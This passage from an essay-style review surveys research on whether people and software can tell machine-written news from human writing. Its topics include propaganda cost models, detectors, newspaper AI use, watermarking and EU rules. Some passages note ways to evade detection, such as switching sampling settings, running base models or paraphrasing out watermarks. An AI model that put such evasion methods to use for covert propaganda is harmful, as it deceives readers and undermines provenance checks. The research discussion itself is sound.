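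That leaves what the readers knew, and general familiarity with AI seems to matter little. One of the non-experts used language models daily, but not for writing. Milička and colleagues found that frequent users of such models did no better than others, with or without feedback. Knowing the subject is not enough. The professionals in the review by Ramos included 63 university lecturers who read academic excerpts in German and correctly identified 57% of the machine-written ones and 64% of the human-written ones. Experience in writing or editing is not enough either, since three of the four non-experts had some.

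Loth and colleagues found that participants who said they were familiar with fake news judged authorship more accurately, and that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts. But nearly all the texts were machine-written, so anyone who began to suspect machine authorship more often would have seemed to improve.

Unlike the other readers, the experts regularly worked on machine-written prose. People who edit a model's drafts know where the text came from, so every job gives them a labelled example. Their experience may therefore have helped them in the same way that feedback helped the Czech readers, but over a much longer period. This is only an inference, because Russell and colleagues did not test anyone before and after they gained the experience. Talent could also matter as much as practice, since six of the ten recruits with suitable backgrounds failed to qualify, although the screening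 articles were unusually hard and some of the six may have been good readers.

The models also differed, since GPT-3 was a base model and the experts read text by chat models, whose further training favours helpful, polished answers. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base and chat versions of the same models continue the same human-written openings, including those of news articles, and kept only continuations close in length to the original. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the chat models' texts as AI-written and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The low rates do not prove that base models write like people, because detectors built mainly to catch chat models might miss other peculiarities of base models.

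However, measurements that use no detector also suggest that base models write more like people than chat models do. Anand and colleagues also measured how much of each text consisted of word sequences found in a large collection of writing from before 2023. The share was highest in human continuations, lower in base models' and lowest in chat models'. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) examined grammatical and rhetorical features and found that chat models differ from people more than base models do. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall, and davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also did well.

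*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs from *The New York Times* with versions written by base models from 2023 and by newer chat models. The chat models used a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary and tended to avoid names, dates and measurements, the same lack of detail that readers noticed in the study by Wang and colleagues. The newer models also differ from the older ones in age and size, so this comparison isolates the effect of training less well than the one by Anand and colleagues.

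The non-experts did no better with GPT-4o's text than OpenAI's participants had with GPT-3's, so a recognisable style does not by itself explain the experts' success. The most likely explanation is that chat models have consistent habits and the experts had read enough of their writing to learn them. None of these studies tested experienced readers on text by a base model, so it is unclear how well such readers would have detected GPT-3's articles in 2020.

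It also seems that nobody has tested such readers on models released in 2026. Software can still find signs of machine authorship in those models' writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked recent chat models to judge whether a human or an AI wrote each of about 36,000 documents, including news. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, as many as the latest version of Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones.

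The models' explanations of their verdicts also included signs a person could look for, such as hedged claims and morals stated outright. Another sign was that Gemini's news articles give invented people the same few common names, much as machine-written text in 2024 often used Emily and Sarah. But these explanations may not reflect what the verdicts depend on, and a person's rules for spotting machine-written text can go out of date as quickly as Expert 3's did with o1-pro.

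## How the result was used in debates about misuse and detection

The first warning came from OpenAI's researchers, who called readers' difficulty in telling GPT-3's news articles from human-written ones "a concerning milestone" in the paper's discussion of misuse. They argued that misinformation, spam, phishing and essay fraud all depend on people who can write well enough, so a model that writes well makes each of them easier.

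"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reported little actual misuse of language models. The researchers had monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. Members often discussed misusing the models after OpenAI released GPT-2 in spring 2019, but since then the researchers had seen fewer experiments and no successful use. State-backed groups don't plan in public, so OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts, who had noticed no change in such groups' operations since GPT-2. Nobody had yet shown convincingly that models were better than existing ways of producing text, and someone would still have to check the output of a disinformation bot that wrote nonsense even 1% of the time. The researchers expected later models to be reliable enough to interest state-backed groups.

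The argument that spread was that readers cannot recognise machine-written news, so deception gets cheaper and therefore does more harm. The 2020 experiment is direct evidence only for the claim about readers, and it probably overstates how well they detect such articles in everyday life. Participants knew that some articles came from a machine and were looking for signs of it, while people reading the news usually are not. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a report on covert propaganda, describes a field experiment closer to real life. Researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to American state legislators, half of them written by GPT-3 and half by students. The legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, with no difference on others.

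### Who relied on the experiment

The 2023 report, several of whose authors worked for AI developers, cites OpenAI's experiment for the finding that people did only slightly better than chance at identifying machine-written articles. The report uses this finding as evidence that models could replace human writers in propaganda. It also cites a study in which GPT-3's propaganda articles were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns.

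The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had made a stronger claim in 2021. In its summary, CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* says GPT-3 produced news stories "that a majority of readers thought were written by humans", but cites no source. If the claim was based on OpenAI's experiment, it went beyond the published figures, which do not include a hit rate. Later results from Clark and colleagues still suggest that the claim was right.

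CSET's main conclusions came from its own trials of GPT-3 on six disinformation tasks. The model could write varied short messages on a theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help, and it did even better with a skilled operator and editor. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) called the results of people working with the model "nothing less than frightening". CSET described automated disinformation as plausible but not inevitable.

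*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reached a conclusion like OpenAI's without using its result. In its first experiment, run in 2019 with GPT-2, about 1,500 people from Mechanical Turk each read one story about North Korea. The story was either a real *New York Times* article or a version that GPT-2 had continued from the article's first sentence or two. The paper concludes that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" the two kinds of text, but participants in this experiment rated the story's credibility and were not asked who they thought had written it.

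Kreps and colleagues also chose the model's best work by hand. They explain in the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* that they discarded stories with grammatical errors, factual errors or sudden changes of subject, because a propagandist with time and good English would do the same. They were not very strict, and kept a story in which an ambassador speaks of North Korea's "legitimate game-show celebrations". OpenAI's program chose among GPT-3's articles only by length, so the later study tested a model more or less on its own, while the earlier one tested a model working with an editor.

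According to Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, some readers could point to grammatical or factual errors in a story and still find it authentic and believable. Better detection skills would not help these readers.

### Whether deception gets cheaper

The 2023 report contains a simple model of the cost. Suppose a propagandist pays writers and reviewers an hourly wage *w*. A person can write *L*ₕ posts an hour or review *L*ᵣ of them, the language model produces each post at a cost *c*, and a share *p* of its posts are usable. Human writers then cost *w*/*L*ₕ per post. With the model, the propagandist has to generate and review 1/*p* posts for each usable one, at a cost of (*c* + *w*/*L*ᵣ)/*p*. The cost of generating text is often negligible, and if *c* is close to zero, the model is cheaper whenever

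*L*ᵣ/*L*ₕ > 1/*p*.

If one in five generated posts is usable, the model saves money when a person can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. If the person can review ten in that time and half are usable, each usable post costs a fifth as much as one written by hand.

OpenAI's experiment is relevant to *p*, the share of outputs that are usable. A program picked the articles without regard to quality, and readers still scored near chance at telling them from human-written ones. This suggests that a large share of GPT-3's short news articles could pass as human-written. But a usable article must also make the propagandist's point, which the experiment did not test.

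A real campaign has since shown the saving. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. Afterward, the site published more disinformation on a wider range of subjects, and its articles remained as persuasive in a survey experiment. OpenAI similarly reported in *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (October 2025) that the users it had banned were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster. But OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, not what operators do with models they download and run themselves.

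Besides paying for writing, an influence campaign needs accounts that look genuine and a way to reach an audience. Cheap generated text provides neither directly, but it removes one way of getting caught. Platforms have often found networks of fake accounts because the accounts posted identical text, whereas a model can word every post differently. A Russian military intelligence operation was exposed after its invented journalists began to plagiarise each other and an editor asked about it. The advantage of varied wording doesn't depend on whether readers can tell a single generated article from a real one.

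### Whether it does more harm

The evidence that machine-written text changes opinions is mixed. Kreps and colleagues found that reading GPT-2's stories did little to change people's views on foreign policy. But in CSET's trial, the share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. The tasks differed, since GPT-2 had continued a news report while CSET's team wanted messages that would persuade. A survey answer given straight after reading is also weak evidence of how long the change will last.

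Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a longer campaign in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing its aim. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved it by 21 points. Secrecy alone may not account for the gap, because the open chatbot discussed the policy directly while the covert one had to wait for the subject to come up. Still, the covert chatbot should have done better if hiding the source were what made machine persuasion powerful. Conversations also differ from news articles, and a shift of 1 point could matter in a close election.

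Propagandists may be trying to entrench people's attitudes rather than change them, and entrenchment is harder to measure. Brookings points out that this was the aim of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind much of the misinformation in the 2016 American election. The 2023 report cites a study of American Twitter users in late 2017 that found contact with the agency's accounts had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. But the report also warns that researchers rarely have a good comparison group and that clicks and shares are poor measures of influence.

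Another possible harm is that people stop trusting genuine news. The same authors cite research in which people who had learned about deepfakes became more likely to think that real videos were fake. Similarly, after Clark and colleagues trained their readers, the readers mistook more human-written news for machine-written news. Repeated warnings that nobody can tell the difference could therefore make people trust genuine news less.

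The claim about cost has good support, at least for the writing itself, but the claim about harm remains largely unproven. The 2020 experiment measured neither cost nor harm.

### Traces that software can find

CSET concluded that because GPT-3's writing is so hard to tell from human writing, defenders should target fake accounts and other infrastructure instead of trying to determine who wrote a text. The advice may be good, but readers' failure to spot machine-written text is a poor reason for it, because software can detect patterns that readers miss. In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI's researchers had suggested that software could do this, citing *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues, 2019).

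A language model that samples words strictly by their probabilities will sometimes produce a very unlikely one, which can turn a sentence into nonsense, so developers often cut off the unlikely words. Ippolito and colleagues generated text with GPT-2 using no cut-off and two common cut-offs. One kept only the 40 most likely words, and the other kept the most likely words that together made up 96% of the probability. For each of the three methods, they trained a version of BERT on 250,000 generated texts and as many human-written ones. They also tested university students who had gone through ten examples as a group. The table shows accuracy on excerpts of 192 words or parts of words.

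| Words the model could choose from | Students | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 likeliest | 64% | 88% |
| The likeliest, up to 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% |
| All words | 71% | 79% |

Software most easily detected the texts that people found hardest to detect. When GPT-2 was limited to 40 candidate words, it made fewer of the absurd choices that people notice, but it overused common words, which software can measure. Up to 80% of these texts began with one of their 500 most common opening words, while it took at least 1,100 opening words to cover the same share of human-written texts.

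The detectors were easy to fool, however. The one trained on text generated under the 40-word rule was right 90% of the time on similar text but only 44% of the time when GPT-2 could use all words, which is worse than guessing. An operator could have evaded it by changing one setting. The Danish detector was tested only on articles by the model it had been trained to detect.

OpenAI released its own general detector in January 2023. By the company's figures, it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be 58.5%, about the same as the Danish readers'. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

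Detectors have improved a great deal since then, as Pangram's results with chat models show. But Anand and colleagues found that Pangram flags little of the text that base models write. A propagandist who can run a downloaded base model may therefore be able to evade it, though such models are harder to direct.

### AI-written articles in American newspapers

Researchers can use a detector with few false alarms to estimate how much machine-written news people already read. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing.

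If only 9% of articles are machine-written, false alarms matter more than missed articles. At that rate, OpenAI's old classifier would be wrong about nearly four in five of the articles it flagged. To measure Pangram's false alarms, Russell and colleagues ran it on opinion pieces that three national newspapers had published before December 2022, when ChatGPT was new and almost nobody could have been using it. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029, or 0.1%. The same rate in the main collection would produce about 170 false alarms among some 17,000 flagged articles, or about 390 at the upper end of the confidence interval.

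But the check used polished English opinion writing, and Pangram might do worse on formulaic local news or in other languages. It flagged 31% of the articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, compared with 8% of those in English. When Russell and colleagues had a model translate 300 English articles, Pangram flagged the translations less often than the originals, so machine translation probably doesn't explain the gap. Some of the researchers worked for Pangram's maker, so a comparison with another detector is useful. The rival detector GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98% of a sample of articles that Pangram had labeled human-written and 78% of those it had labeled AI-generated. If GPTZero were right about every disagreement, the share of fully AI-generated articles would fall by about 1 point, but Pangram would also have missed AI writing in about 1.5% of all articles.

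Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that 193 of the authors and 188 of the publishers had said nothing about AI. They cite OpenAI's 2020 experiment and later studies as evidence that readers rarely notice AI writing without cues or experience, and argue that newspapers should therefore tell readers when they use AI.

The newspaper study also shows that propagandists, the main concern in the debate after 2020, are not alone in benefiting when readers cannot recognize AI-written text. Ordinary newsrooms and contributors were using AI for weather reports, health stories and advice columns. The rate of AI use was lower at papers with a circulation above 100,000 than at smaller ones, 1.7% compared with 9.3%. These ordinary uses can still mislead people. In a manual check of 100 articles of each kind, Russell and colleagues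 found at least one invented or incorrect claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones.

### Marking text at the source

Developers can add a deliberate trace to a model's text instead of looking for accidental ones. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this. Before the model generates each word, a secret rule based on the preceding word divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the program makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the rule can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

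Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. A human-written text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. A watermarked text with 130 green words is more than four standard deviations above that, and only about one human-written text in 90,000 would have that many by chance. In a 50-word text with the same proportion of green words, the excess is only about two standard deviations, and roughly one human-written text in 60 would match it by chance.

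Plain text is hard to watermark partly because a news article is short and has far fewer places to hide a signal than an image with millions of pixels. News is also full of names, quotations and figures, which leave the model little choice of words. Paraphrasing replaces many of the watermarked words, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the watermark out.

Provenance records are a different approach, of the kind Loth and colleagues recommend. They are signed data attached to a file that show where it came from and how it was made or edited. A publisher can use them to vouch for its own articles, but the record is lost when someone copies the words into a post, and a missing record does not prove that a machine wrote the text.

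Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt from this requirement. Anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that use. The act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, although the European Commission later proposed giving systems already on the market more time to meet the marking requirement.

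The disclosure duty has a large exception for news. It does not apply to text that has been through human review or editorial control, as long as someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A European newspaper that meets both conditions could therefore publish an AI-written article without a label.
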